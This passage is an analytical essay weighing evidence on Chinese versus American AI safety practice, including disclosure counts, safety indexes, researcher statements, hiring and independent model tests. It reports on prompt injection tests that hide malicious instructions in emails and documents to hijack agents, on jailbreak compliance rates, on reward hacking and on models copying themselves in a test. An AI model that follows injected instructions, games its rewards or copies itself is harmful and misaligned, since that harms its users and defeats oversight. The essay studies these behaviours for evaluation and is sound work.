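California may soon require more. On 18 November 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom recommended that the state set baseline standards and mandate independent testing during training, development and deployment. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that the state could also order the emergency shutdown of a dangerous model and cap the use of AI to design its own successors. Newsom had already signed one law that sets up a framework for independent organisations to assess models and another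 that creates a register of AI auditors. The recommendations aren't law, so an official in Beijing who counted them as American safety practice would make the same mistake as an American who counted Framework 3.0 as Chinese practice.

The federal government has no comparable law for developers of frontier models, but in June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 within days of its launch, citing national security. Dean Ball, quoted by ChinaTalk, calls the result a "de facto involuntary licensing pre-approval regime". A developer facing such a regime has a strong reason to test for whatever worries officials at the time. But because the government intervenes case by case, outsiders can't look up a list of tests that every American model has passed.

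*Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that China's calls for international cooperation would be more credible if it passed a law at least as strong as SB 53. It also predicts that American leaders won't take Chinese speeches seriously as long as every Chinese frontier company has worse safety and transparency practices than xAI. By summer 2026, however, the Future of Life Institute was grading two Chinese companies above xAI.

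### Counting the test reports

SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, has made the most thorough count of Chinese test reports. In October 2026 it published a review of 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 by nine companies: Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. It found published safety results for 31 of the models (3.6%). Nine (1.1%) had results published by the day of launch.

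According to Arab48, the researchers collected 741 models meant for products and 116 research models, and recorded when each became public, under what licence, and whether people could download its weights. They then searched model cards, release notes and technical reports for a result on harmful output, jailbreaks, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities. They accepted a number or a substantive finding, but not a general statement that the company had trained its model to be safe, so DeepSeek's description of its own testing would not qualify.

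They also didn't extend a result for a main model to its other sizes and versions. This is reasonable, because a smaller or retrained version may refuse less reliably than the original, but it has a large effect on the percentages. A company that tests its main model, publishes the results, and releases the model in eight sizes with two versions of each gets credit for one release in 16, or about 6%. Another company that runs the same tests on a model with only one version gets 100%.

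SemiAnalysis warned readers against ranking the companies by safety, because the companies name and divide their models differently. These differences also affect the total. Alibaba, for example, publishes its Qwen models in many sizes, and a few companies with long lists of variants can pull down the figure for all nine. The count also includes releases from 2021 and most of 2022, before ChatGPT, when few developers published this sort of test.

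The researchers found no safety results for 813 releases. Antipov adds that 16 releases got safety results after launch, with a median delay of 42 days and a maximum of 349. These figures don't quite add up. Nine of the 31 had results by launch and 16 got them afterwards, which leaves six without a stated date, and 13 of the 857 releases are in neither the 31 nor the 813. The discrepancies are too small to change the overall picture.

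The published results were also narrow. Of the nine documents available by launch, four described how safely the model behaved, and only three covered cyberattacks or biological risks. The document for Z.ai's GLM-5.3 came closest to a proper assessment of dangerous capabilities. Developers published no results for 93% of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering and were improving fastest. According to the Reuters report in The Indian Express, no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public tests of all three of cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks.

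That last finding is more troubling than the 3.6% because it doesn't depend on how variants are counted. Even if every size of Qwen were given credit for the main model's tests, there would still be no complete set of dangerous-capability results.

Antipov's article shows how easily a lack of disclosure can be reported as poor safety practice. He states clearly that the missing results don't mean developers skipped internal checks, but his headline says that China threw out safety rules to beat Silicon Valley.

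SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American developers, and nobody else seems to have produced one. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published system cards or similar reports for some of their major releases. If researchers counted every size, update and research model those companies had released since 2021, the American figure would surely be below 100%, perhaps far below. Stanford's AI Index for 2026 offers a rough substitute. According to the summary in Blockport's *US-China AI Gap Narrows; Safety Benchmarks Lag* (2026), developers don't report standardised measures of safety for most frontier models, American and Chinese. American companies probably disclose more, but it is impossible to say whether they disclose twice as much or 20 times as much.

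Concordia's finding that five of ten leading Chinese companies reported results between June 2025 and May 2026 is compatible with SemiAnalysis's figure of 3.6%. Concordia counted companies, while SemiAnalysis counted releases, so a company that published results for one model and none for the next 40 would count as reporting in Concordia's figure but add 40 releases without results to SemiAnalysis's. Concordia also looked at a single recent year. Which figure people quote will depend on whether they want to defend or attack China's record.

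State institutes can publish test results too. CAICT, the research institute under China's industry ministry, released evaluations of 15 models in July 2025: two from DeepSeek, nine from Alibaba and four from Zhipu. It rated the risk of one model as controllable, three as low and nine as medium. But ChinAI notes that CAICT reports most of its results without naming the models. So a foreign reader learns that a state institute is testing Chinese models and finding problems, without being able to tell which companies' models have them.

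CAICT has expanded its testing in some areas and narrowed it in others. In November 2025 it published full results on the security of coding models for the first time, according to Concordia's newsletter, AI Safety in China. The first version of its general safety benchmark, in April 2024, included questions about a model's "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity". ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* points out that the May 2025 update covered only hallucination, which means confidently stating things that are false. CAICT was still issuing regular updates, so an analyst who only counted its publications would have missed this change.

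### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns to reduce risks from AI, tries to judge developers in both countries by the same standards. For the fourth edition of its AI Safety Index, published in July 2026, it collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, from public documents and a survey it sent to the companies. Seven outside experts then read the evidence on 37 indicators in six areas and graded each company from A to F in each area. The institute averaged their grades.

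| Company | Home | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | C+ | C+ | B− | B− | Yes |
| OpenAI | US | C | C+ | C | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | US/UK | C | C+ | C | C | Yes |
| Meta | US | D+ | D+ | D− | C− | Yes |
| Z.ai | China | D− | F | C− | D− | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D− | F | C− | D− | No |
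| xAI | US | F | D− | F | D | No |
| DeepSeek | China | F | F | D− | F | No |
| Mistral | France | F | F | F | F | No |

The three companies that failed come from three regions, which led the institute to call inadequate safety a global problem. That is fair, though the four best grades all went to American-owned companies. Nationality doesn't predict the grade well enough to replace looking at the company, since knowing only that a developer is American doesn't tell you whether it is more like Anthropic or xAI.

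The index's grades depend heavily on what companies disclose. The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, but answering also raises a company's grade directly, because taking part is one of the 37 indicators. The answers also give the experts evidence they can't get elsewhere. If Alibaba ran excellent tests, published none and ignored the survey, the experts could hardly give it more than an F for risk assessment.

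The grades for current harms depend less on documents, because that area includes four sets of benchmarks that measure how models behave. Z.ai and Alibaba got a C− there, better than Meta's D− and xAI's F. In risk assessment, which relies on reports of internal and outside tests, both Chinese companies scored below Meta and xAI. This pattern is what we would expect if the Chinese companies were better at safety than at writing about it. But the current harms area also covers watermarks, privacy and military use, and Chinese law requires labels on AI-generated content, so regulation may explain part of their grade.

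The institute's experts thought that the ratings of Z.ai and Alibaba largely reflected Chinese regulation and showed little independent leadership on safety. Asia Financial's *Chinese Firms Fare Worst As Study Finds AI Majors Fail Safety Test* reports that reviewers of the previous edition, from December 2025, had praised the same regulation for giving Chinese companies a stronger baseline than Western ones on some indicators, through binding rules on content labels and incident reporting.

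Five of the indicators concern voluntary commitments: reporting to a G7 scheme, the European Union's code of practice, the Seoul commitments, a 2025 statement on superintelligence, and the institute's own survey. None of these is Chinese, so a company gets no credit under them for signing the Chinese industry commitments. This omission matters little, because signing those commitments shows little about a company's safety practice.

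Language is probably a smaller obstacle than secrecy. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai write many of their technical reports in English, and one of the seven experts, Yi Zeng, is a professor at Renmin University in Beijing. An index compiled entirely in Chinese would include more policies and standards, but it would still lack the test reports that companies file with regulators, which aren't public.

The grades also date quickly. DeepSeek got its F for safety frameworks before it published its short-lived policy of December 2026.

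### Would a careful developer have published?

A careful American developer has reason to publish test results because California requires some of them, corporate customers ask for them, and competitors publish theirs. In China no law requires a developer to publish tests of dangerous capabilities, and a company can satisfy its regulator in private. China's commerce ministry has also proposed restricting exports of AI tools that can attack infrastructure, so a Chinese company that announces a high score for hacking may give officials a reason to block sales of the model abroad. Not publishing results is therefore weaker evidence against a Chinese developer than against an American one.

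The SemiAnalysis count puts a limit on how weak. Let p be the share of Chinese releases that come from careful developers, a the share of those releases with published results, and b the share among releases from careless developers. Then:

pa + (1 − p)b = 0.036

Since b can't be negative, a is at most 0.036/p. Suppose an outsider thinks one release in four comes from a careful developer. Then careful developers publish results for at most 14.5% of their releases. The likelihood ratio for a release without results is (1 − a)/(1 − b), which is at least 1 − a, or about 0.86. Such a release should therefore lower the outsider's estimate that the developer is careful by at most about three percentage points, from 25% to 22%.

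A missing disclosure could be strong evidence of carelessness only if careful releases were extremely rare. If one release in 25 were careful, careful releases could be as little as a tenth as likely as careless ones to lack a disclosure, but an outsider who believed that would already have presumed the release careless before looking at it. The 3.6% disclosure rate is therefore good evidence that Chinese developers disclose little, but not that any particular developer is careless.

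A full year without publishing anything could be a much worse sign than one missing report, but Concordia's count alone doesn't show whether it is. Half of the companies in the count published something. If one in four companies is careful, all the careful ones could have been in that half, in which case a year of silence would prove carelessness. But careful and careless companies could equally have published at the same rate, and then silence would be no evidence either way.

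Laws that require companies to publish safety frameworks make the act of publishing less informative. Before SB 53, developers chose whether to write one. Now every large developer covered by the law must have one, so its existence doesn't help distinguish careful developers from careless ones (a ratio of 1). Readers have to look at the contents, such as whether the company set measurable thresholds and specified who can stop a release. The Future of Life Institute found that even the fuller frameworks of 2026 sometimes lacked both. A Chinese developer that publishes a framework voluntarily reveals more. If 10 in 100 careful Chinese developers would publish one, and 4 in 100 careless ones would (invented numbers again), the ratio is 2.5.

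Careless developers can publish flattering results almost as easily as careful ones, by running an easy test and reporting the score, but they have less reason to publish bad results. In one of its technical papers, DeepSeek reported that jailbreaks worked on its model up to three times as often as on comparable models from Alibaba, Anthropic and OpenAI. Lingua Sinica uses the figure to criticise the company. The figure does reflect badly on the model, but it is mildly good evidence about DeepSeek's safety practice, since the company had to run the comparison to get the number and could have left it out. Publishing it on the company's home page would have been a stronger signal, because few customers would see it deep in a technical paper.

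## What do researchers' statements, papers and jobs show?

Companies word their frameworks and system cards carefully. Researchers often speak more freely, but those who do may lack inside knowledge. A professor who warns about AI may never have worked in a leading laboratory, and an engineer who works in one may be afraid to talk. How much a researcher's statement counts as evidence therefore depends on what the speaker risked or gave up to make it, and on how close they are to decisions about testing and release.

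### Scientists' warnings

The best-known Chinese warnings come from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings at which Chinese and Western scientists agree on joint statements. One of the main conveners is Andrew Yao, a professor at Tsinghua University and China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. The statements warn that rogue AI systems or malicious use of AI could threaten human survival (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*). In March 2024 the participants met in Beijing and proposed red lines, including that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without human approval, or help people build weapons of mass destruction.

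Yao says similar things at home. At a government-backed conference in Shanghai in July 2024, he said that people had found a way to create a species far more powerful than themselves, and that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". That makes it harder to dismiss his signature as a show for foreigners.

Such warnings have become less risky to make. Singer and colleagues trace the concern to a small group of Chinese scientists in the late 2010s, when it had no official backing. In July 2024 the Communist Party's leadership called for a system to supervise AI safety, and in July 2026 Xi Jinping spoke of loss of control. The early warnings are better evidence of sincere worry, because a professor who raised the subject in 2018 risked looking eccentric, while one who raises it now is agreeing with the president.

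Experts with official ties don't all agree with Yao. AI Safety in China, Concordia's newsletter, describes a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people at most mental work, might escape human control. But the think tank ranked the risk a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely soon. This suggests that the experts aren't all repeating one official line, and that Yao may not be typical.

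None of the best-known signatories decides what DeepSeek or Moonshot tests. People from Yao's undergraduate programme have gone to some of China's leading AI start-ups, and they may bring his views with them. The signatures are good evidence against the claim that Chinese scientists regard talk of catastrophe as a Western fantasy, but very weak evidence about any company's safety practice.

### China's counterpart to an AI safety institute

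During the Paris summit in February 2025, several of these scientists and policy experts launched the China AI Safety and Development Association. Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs, presented it as China's equivalent of the AI safety institutes that Britain and the United States had announced in 2023.

But Singer and colleagues, who drew on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language documents, found that the Chinese association seemed to have no staff, research teams or budget of its own. The British institute had more than 100 staff and a budget of £50 million a year. The association was a network of existing bodies, including Tsinghua, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and research groups under the industry ministry. Some of its members tested models, but the association didn't. Its website appeared to exist only in English, and its name put safety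 before development in English but after it in Chinese.

After Britain and the United States announced their AI safety institutes, several Chinese groups seemed to compete to become the counterpart, and websites appeared that claimed to represent a Chinese institute. The government avoided having to pick a winner by forming the association as a network of existing bodies. Singer and colleagues think that the experts behind the association fear a catastrophe, while the government probably backed it mainly to gain a place in international discussions. If they are right, an American sceptic who called the association a façade would be partly correct, but it can still give worried scientists more influence at home.

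They proposed watching the World AI Conference in Shanghai that July to see how seriously top leaders engaged with the risks of the most advanced AI, and whether concrete commitments followed. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* reports that the association hosted the conference's first plenary on AI safety, where the head of a major state-affiliated think tank warned that people could misuse AI to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The conference also issued an action plan with detailed safety proposals, but it was unclear how anyone would carry them out. The association had gained prominence, but there was little sign yet of new duties for developers.

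By the next conference, in July 2026, some visitors were more impressed. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), Paul Triolo of the Asia Society describes a growing division of labour in which Shanghai AI Laboratory builds tools for testing advanced models while institutes in Beijing work out which risks to test for. However, he found little public evidence that the Shanghai laboratory has legal authority to demand access to unreleased models from companies such as Alibaba or DeepSeek. Without that access, even excellent Chinese testers might know little more than foreigners about what those companies do before a release.

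### What founders and engineers say

The people who run the laboratories know how their labs handle safety, but they also have investors and regulators to please. Xiao (2026) writes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek and Tang Jie of Z.ai have both discussed AGI in public and emphasised safety evaluation and responsible deployment. Xiao, deputy director of Tsinghua CISS, was arguing for talks between the two governments and didn't quote either man. Liang and Tang may be sincere, but a founder who only wanted to stay on good terms with Beijing would have said much the same in the summer of 2026.

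Remarks to investors may be more candid. In May 2026 Liang spoke at an investor meeting, and a transcript later spread online. According to The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit*, he said the company put AGI before profit and would probably keep its most advanced models open-source. The news site Huxiu (虎嗅) published the whole transcript in *梁文锋投资者交流会* (2026), but warned that neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed it. Software had transcribed the speech without separating the speakers, and Huxiu had not checked the text against the original recording.

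If the transcript is accurate, Liang expects models to start improving themselves once they can keep learning. Huxiu's summary has five headings, on the company's vision, technical plans, revenue, competition and organisation. Safety isn't one of them, but that is weak evidence of indifference, because investors would have asked mostly about money and a summary of a long meeting leaves a lot out.

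Liang's remarks were also a poor guide to what DeepSeek did next. He told investors that even the company's strongest future models would be open. Less than seven months later, DeepSeek wrote a policy making the release of its most capable weights depend on a safety analysis.

Engineers' technical work reflects practice more closely than their employers' speeches do. In October 2026 Concordia AI's newsletter covered how DeepSeek reduces reward hacking, in which an AI agent finds a way to score well without doing the task properly. Engineers who work on this know that their agents don't always do what was intended. But an agent that fakes its results is also a bad product, so even a company with no interest in safety would want to fix the problem.

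Arab48 reports that a DeepSeek engineer named Liu wrote on WeChat that he didn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to make the most advanced AI open and cheap for everyone. He compared one company's control of AGI to Nazi Germany getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. DeepSeek didn't adopt his view. The post is unusually blunt, but a Chinese engineer risks little by attacking American companies. Liu was worried about who would control AI, and his argument doesn't depend on whether Anthropic tests its models well.

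Alvin Wang Graylin, also of the Asia Society, heard a less flattering account of Chinese laboratories at the 2026 conference. He reports that developers follow the government's safety rules, find them burdensome, and mostly don't treat loss of control as a priority. Several people told him that if Washington cared about safety, it would let China have more computing power, because laboratories short of resources are more likely to cut corners.

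The people who made that last remark wanted chips, so they had a reason to make it whether or not anyone had dropped a safety test. An American official might treat it as a confession, but at most it makes a lack of resources a more plausible explanation for poor safety practice.

### Counting safety papers

Concordia keeps a database of Chinese papers on the safety of advanced AI. The monthly number rose from a couple in 2023 to 50 or 60 by mid-2026, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*, a podcast in which host Nathan Labenz reports on a two-week trip. He estimates that the United States and other English-speaking countries produce between 50 and a few hundred a month. Even if the total number of Chinese AI papers had tripled in those years, a tenfold rise in safety papers would mean that safety's share had more than tripled.

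The term "safety paper" covers a fairly broad range of work. For the 2024 edition of its report on China, Concordia AI collected published papers and preprints, which researchers post before peer review. The topics included alignment, resistance to jailbreaks, tests for dangerous capabilities, and methods for interpreting what happens inside a model and for tracing the origin of AI-generated material. Concordia noticed more work on power-seeking AI and on chemical and biological misuse, whereas earlier tests had concentrated on toxic language, bias and forbidden content. A monthly total of papers can't show this change, because a small improvement in jailbreak defence counts as much as a study of AI escaping control.

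The database can also miss work. At an event connected with the Shanghai conference, Labenz saw a talk on a method for confining a model's hazardous abilities to particular parts of it, so that a developer could switch off or remove those parts. This could be very useful for open-weight models. He thought it closely resembled a project involving Anthropic, but he couldn't find the Chinese paper online.

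Shanghai AI Laboratory accounts for roughly one in ten of the papers, according to ChinaTalk, and The Cognitive Revolution describes Chinese safety research as based mainly at universities. This limits what the count can show about companies. In December 2024, for example, researchers at Fudan University reported that models from Meta and Alibaba could make working copies of themselves in a test. Alibaba had released its model about three months earlier. The paper shows that people at Fudan took the danger seriously, but not whether Alibaba had run such a test before the release.

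Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish many safety papers, some of which describe faults in their own models. These papers are more direct evidence of a company's practice than a university's paper about that company's model, though the companies choose which findings to publish.

The growth in Chinese papers, like the Shanghai laboratory's framework, makes lack of expertise a less plausible excuse for a company that doesn't test for loss of control.

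### Jobs and departments

Job advertisements are harder to fake than speeches, because a company that describes a job wrongly will get the wrong applicants. In *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings*, Wu, Denain and Ho (2026) used advertisements from DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Z.ai, ByteDance and Alibaba to study which chips the companies use and which products they are building. They classified the work into areas such as coding, robotics and voice. They didn't report how many jobs were in safety, which doesn't mean there were none. Someone could count the safety jobs in the same advertisements and compare the number with that for American companies.

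Wu and colleagues found that the Chinese companies asked technical applicants for an average of 1.6 years' experience, compared with 5.5 at American ones. These averages count advertisements with no stated requirement as zero years. Among advertisements that gave a figure, the Chinese average was 3.4 years. If safety teams follow the same pattern, Chinese ones may have fewer senior people who could persuade a manager to delay a release.

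Job advertisements would still miss staff who are transferred within a company. In October 2026 Seed, ByteDance's AI research unit, announced a department called Seed Model-Alignment & Preparedness. Lianhe Zaobao's *字节跳动设立AI安全与对齐部门 防范AI代理风险* reports that an existing responsible AI team and some people from the chatbot team would move into it. The department will write rules for how models should behave, train models to follow them, run safety tests and monitor risks, including the risk of models helping with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Its leader, Yan Lin, reports directly to the head of Seed.

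This is much better evidence of care than a signature on a pledge. ByteDance has to pay these people, and someone one step below the head of Seed is more likely than a compliance officer elsewhere in the company to hear about a rushed release. But the reporting line doesn't show whether Yan can stop a release, which matters most.

Seed also planned to recruit 10 researchers in Beijing, Shanghai and San Jose, according to The News International's *China's ByteDance makes major AI safety push with global hiring drive*. That is a modest number compared with the nearly 100 jobs Seed had open in the United States alone in February 2026, a figure reported in The Business Times' *ByteDance building out artificial intelligence team in US*. IT Masters Mag's *ByteDance crea equipo de seguridad de AI* reported that Seed promised long-term investment, resources in keeping with research on its most advanced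 models, and independent testing.

OpenAI made a similar promise in July 2023, when it pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a new team working on aligning very powerful AI. It disbanded the team less than a year later, and *Fortune* reported that the team had never received that share. Until ByteDance's researchers have used the computers, outsiders should give its promise no more credit than OpenAI's deserved.

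Chinese media called Seed the first leading AI laboratory in China to set up a separate safety and alignment department. Shanghai AI Laboratory already had a dedicated safety programme, so the claim holds only for companies, if at all. Lianhe Zaobao reports that most Chinese developers had handled this work within their general compliance systems, which fits what Graylin heard in Shanghai. Other companies may therefore have people doing safety work whom an outsider would miss by looking only for a safety department.

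Analysts can just as easily overestimate a rival's safety work. In August 2026 ByteDance reportedly formed a separate department for AI data and safety, led by a former TikTok executive. TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026) lists mostly data work for the company's models: finding, generating, cleaning and checking data. An analyst who counted departments with "safety" in their names would have credited ByteDance with two in three months.

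### Independent money

Someone in China who wants to work on AI safety outside a company or the state has few options. ChinaTalk attributes this to both the law and a lack of interest among donors. The Charity Law of 2016 puts charitable work under the leadership of the Communist Party. Another law from the same year requires foreign non-profits to register or work through an approved Chinese partner, under the supervision of the public-security authorities. Over the following years, many Chinese non-profits that had received 80–90% of their money from abroad came to raise that share at home.

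China also has much less charitable money, and most of it goes to established causes such as health and education. Chinese charities received about $21 billion in 2023, compared with $557 billion in the United States. ChinaTalk estimates that Western philanthropists spend $250–600 million a year on AI safety, while independent groups in China have almost nothing. State-backed bodies do some safety work, but they have other jobs too. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, for example, also trains models to be more capable.

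Because of this shortage, fewer independent people can notice if a company like Alibaba stops testing its models. The United States has an advantage here, but it isn't entirely secure. ChinaTalk expects Western funding to pass $1 billion a year once Anthropic and OpenAI go public, but donors who grew rich from those companies might be slower to fund research that embarrasses the companies.

### Whom outsiders hear from

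Chinese scholars can talk about AI risk, but within limits. University presidents are generally Party officials, and Singer and colleagues say this keeps research in line with national goals. Labenz asked a professor who had published extensively on AI safety whether colleagues read *AI 2027*, an American scenario about a dangerous race between the US and China. The professor said no, because it was "too political". Researchers who avoid the subject for that reason may still worry about it.

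Labenz also guesses that Chinese companies think setting standards is the government's job and would see publishing their own as overstepping. If he is right, that could explain why even a careful company might not publish a safety framework.

Foreigners also tend to meet an unusual group of Chinese experts. Suppose that 20% of Chinese AI scholars are seriously worried about catastrophe, and that a worried scholar is ten times as likely as an unworried one to attend a meeting with foreigners (both numbers are invented). If s is the share who are worried and k is how many times likelier they are to attend, the share of worried scholars at the meeting is

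ks / (ks + 1 − s)

or about 71%. A visitor could describe everyone in the room accurately and still be badly wrong about the country. Graylin and Triolo attended the same conference, but Graylin's account relies on people at laboratories and contacts close to regulators, while Triolo's is mostly about institutions that specialise in safety. That alone could explain why Triolo came home more hopeful.

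Official meetings have a different bias. When the American and Chinese governments discussed AI in Geneva in 2024, the Americans brought technical experts to talk about extreme risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment. China sent foreign-policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its export controls, so the Americans could have learned little there about how AI is tested in China.

An anonymous survey would reach researchers who never meet foreigners. In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. Those who had studied in Asia expected machines to outperform people at every task in about 30 years, while those who had studied in North America expected it to take 74. The survey is old and its figure for Asia is not specific to China, but it gives little reason to think that researchers who had studied in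 Asia considered powerful AI too distant to worry about.

Researchers may also become harder to meet. Xiao argues that they need to be able to attend technical exchanges without fear of harming their employers or making later travel more difficult. If cautious researchers stay away, outsiders will increasingly hear from those with official protection or little to lose.

### Dissent in American laboratories

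American staff can't speak entirely freely either. In May 2024 *Vox* reported that people leaving OpenAI had to promise never to criticise the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher there, refused to sign, although he expected this to cost him about $1.7 million. OpenAI then dropped the requirement. His willingness to lose the money is evidence that he was sincere, but outsiders can't learn from it which tests OpenAI ran.

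Jan Leike, who had helped lead the team that OpenAI disbanded, was closer to the decisions. When he resigned that month, he wrote that safety had taken second place to new products and that his team had struggled to get computing power. He soon joined Anthropic, a competitor, so he had some interest in OpenAI looking bad, but his complaint about computing power matches *Fortune*'s report.

Two months later, OpenAI employees told *The Washington Post* that the company had squeezed safety tests of its GPT-4o model into about a week to meet a launch date. OpenAI denied cutting corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its staff. If the employees were right, OpenAI took a shortcut. They named the model, the safety measure and the reason for the hurry, details that outsiders almost never learn from a published framework.

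A Beijing official who counted such complaints might conclude that American laboratories are far more careless than Chinese ones. But the count depends on how likely people are to speak. Suppose that n employees know that their company dropped a test, and each independently has a chance c of saying so in public. The probability that nobody does is

P(silence | test dropped) = (1 − c)ⁿ

Suppose a company has dropped a safety practice, and each of its 20 employees independently has a 5% chance of speaking out. The probability that all of them stay silent is about 36%. If nobody complains when a company has dropped nothing, silence has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.36, or about 2.8, in the company's favour. If fear of punishment cuts each person's chance of speaking out to 0.2%, the probability of silence rises to 96% and the ratio falls to 1.04. With these invented numbers, outsiders can take some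 comfort from silence among staff at an American laboratory, but almost none from silence at a Chinese one.

The formula probably makes the American laboratory look better than it should, because its employees don't decide independently whether to speak up. In June 2024, 13 current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that broad confidentiality agreements stopped people from raising concerns. They added that ordinary whistleblower laws cover illegal acts, while many AI dangers were not yet regulated. California's SB 53 now protects some staff who report catastrophic risks. But when a company is about to go public, nearly all its employees have a reason to keep quiet at the same time.

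## What does testing a rival's models show?

An outsider can test a rival's model without relying on insiders to speak up. If the developer has released the weights, the tester can download them and run the model on their own computers; otherwise, they can use the company's public service. The same tests work on American and Chinese models, so testing is the most direct way to compare them. But the results are much better evidence about the models than about the people who built them.

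### How the tests work

The simplest test is to give every model the same list of harmful requests, such as requests for help with a cyberattack, and record how often each one complies. The tester makes the requests plainly first, then with jailbreaks. Another AI model usually grades the answers. Some testers also measure how much relevant detail an answer contains, because a jailbroken model may appear to comply without providing anything useful.

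Testing for agent hijacking takes more preparation. The tester builds a simulated office with emails, a calendar and documents, hides malicious instructions in one of them, and asks the agent to do ordinary work. The attack succeeds if the agent follows the hidden instructions. To test for dangerous capabilities, the tester might ask an agent to attack a simulated company network and see how far it gets.

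A model that resists every known attack may still be easy to hijack with a new one, so NIST recommends devising fresh attacks and trying them repeatedly. If an attack works with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that it works at least once in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

An attack that works only 2% of the time has a 64% chance of working at least once in 50 attempts.

The choice of attacks can also favour one side. In a hijacking competition held with the security company Gray Swan, NIST found that attacks which worked on robust models tended to work on weaker ones too, but not the other way round. A tester who developed all their attacks on a weak Chinese model could therefore make a strong American one look safer than it is.

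### DeepSeek against American models

The best-known comparison comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the NIST centre that found security shortcomings in DeepSeek's models. In September 2025, it compared DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 (an updated R1) and V3.1 with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4.

Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely as the American frontier models to follow malicious instructions. In a simulation, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

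The jailbreak result is easier to interpret because it includes both rates. For the agent result, CAISI's announcement gave only the ratio. Twelve times as likely could mean 12% against 1% or 84% against 7%, and a business deciding whether to let an agent read its email would want to know which.

CAISI had reasons to want DeepSeek to do badly. It belongs to the Commerce Department, and it had to evaluate Chinese models under President Trump's AI Action Plan. Commerce secretary Howard Lutnick presented the results as proof that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. But anyone could download the same DeepSeek models and repeat the tests. DeepSeek had also found in its own tests that its model was easier to jailbreak than its competitors' models.

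In the comparison, DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. This may partly reflect compliance with Chinese law, which requires developers to train and test their models for political content. The finding matters to anyone who wants accurate answers, but it isn't evidence that DeepSeek was careless.

Cisco, an American network security company, had tested R1 early in 2025. SecurityWeek reports that it ran an automatic jailbreaking method on 50 harmful requests, and R1 complied with all of them. OpenAI's o1 complied with 26%, and the other models with between 36% and 96%, the highest being Meta's Llama 3.1. Meta is American, so Chinese attitudes to safety can't explain why its model scored almost as badly as R1.

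Cisco suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods might have damaged the model's safety mechanisms, which would make the poor score a side effect of saving money. DeepSeek would have been cutting corners if it had known about the damage and released the model anyway, but Cisco's test couldn't show what DeepSeek knew.

### Newer models from Z.ai and Moonshot

More recent results are mixed. CAISI evaluated Z.ai's GLM-5.2 about three weeks after its release in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model resisted hijacking well. CAISI hid 31 publicly known attacks in emails, calendar events and documents, and none succeeded. It then used an automated system to devise new attacks for each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more of these than the other open-weight models, but fewer than the closed American ones.

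This shows that a Chinese company could build an open-weight model that was fairly hard to hijack. It doesn't prove that Chinese models in general had improved since the DeepSeek tests, because both the developer and the attacks were different.

GLM-5.2 also refused most of 30 plainly malicious requests about cyberattacks. Public jailbreaks tended to make its answers less detailed. But when CAISI, without stating a malicious purpose, gave it 10 tasks that involved turning known software flaws into working attacks, it never refused. It answered sensitive questions about biology less often than the other Chinese models in the test but much more often than the American ones.

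In July, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten.

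The simulated network had no active defenders, so a real company might have stopped the attack. Still, one success in ten makes it harder to argue that Moonshot's models are too weak to need safeguards against cyberattacks.

Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of this. But the testers had switched off the safeguards that American companies put around their models, to measure what the models could do. The scores therefore compare the models' ability to attack a network, not their willingness. The public versions of the American models would probably have refused more often, but this test didn't measure how much more.

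Several organisations tested GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that Irregular, an AI security company, had it attempt 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. The model completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, and refused none of the offensive tasks. GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical assessment.

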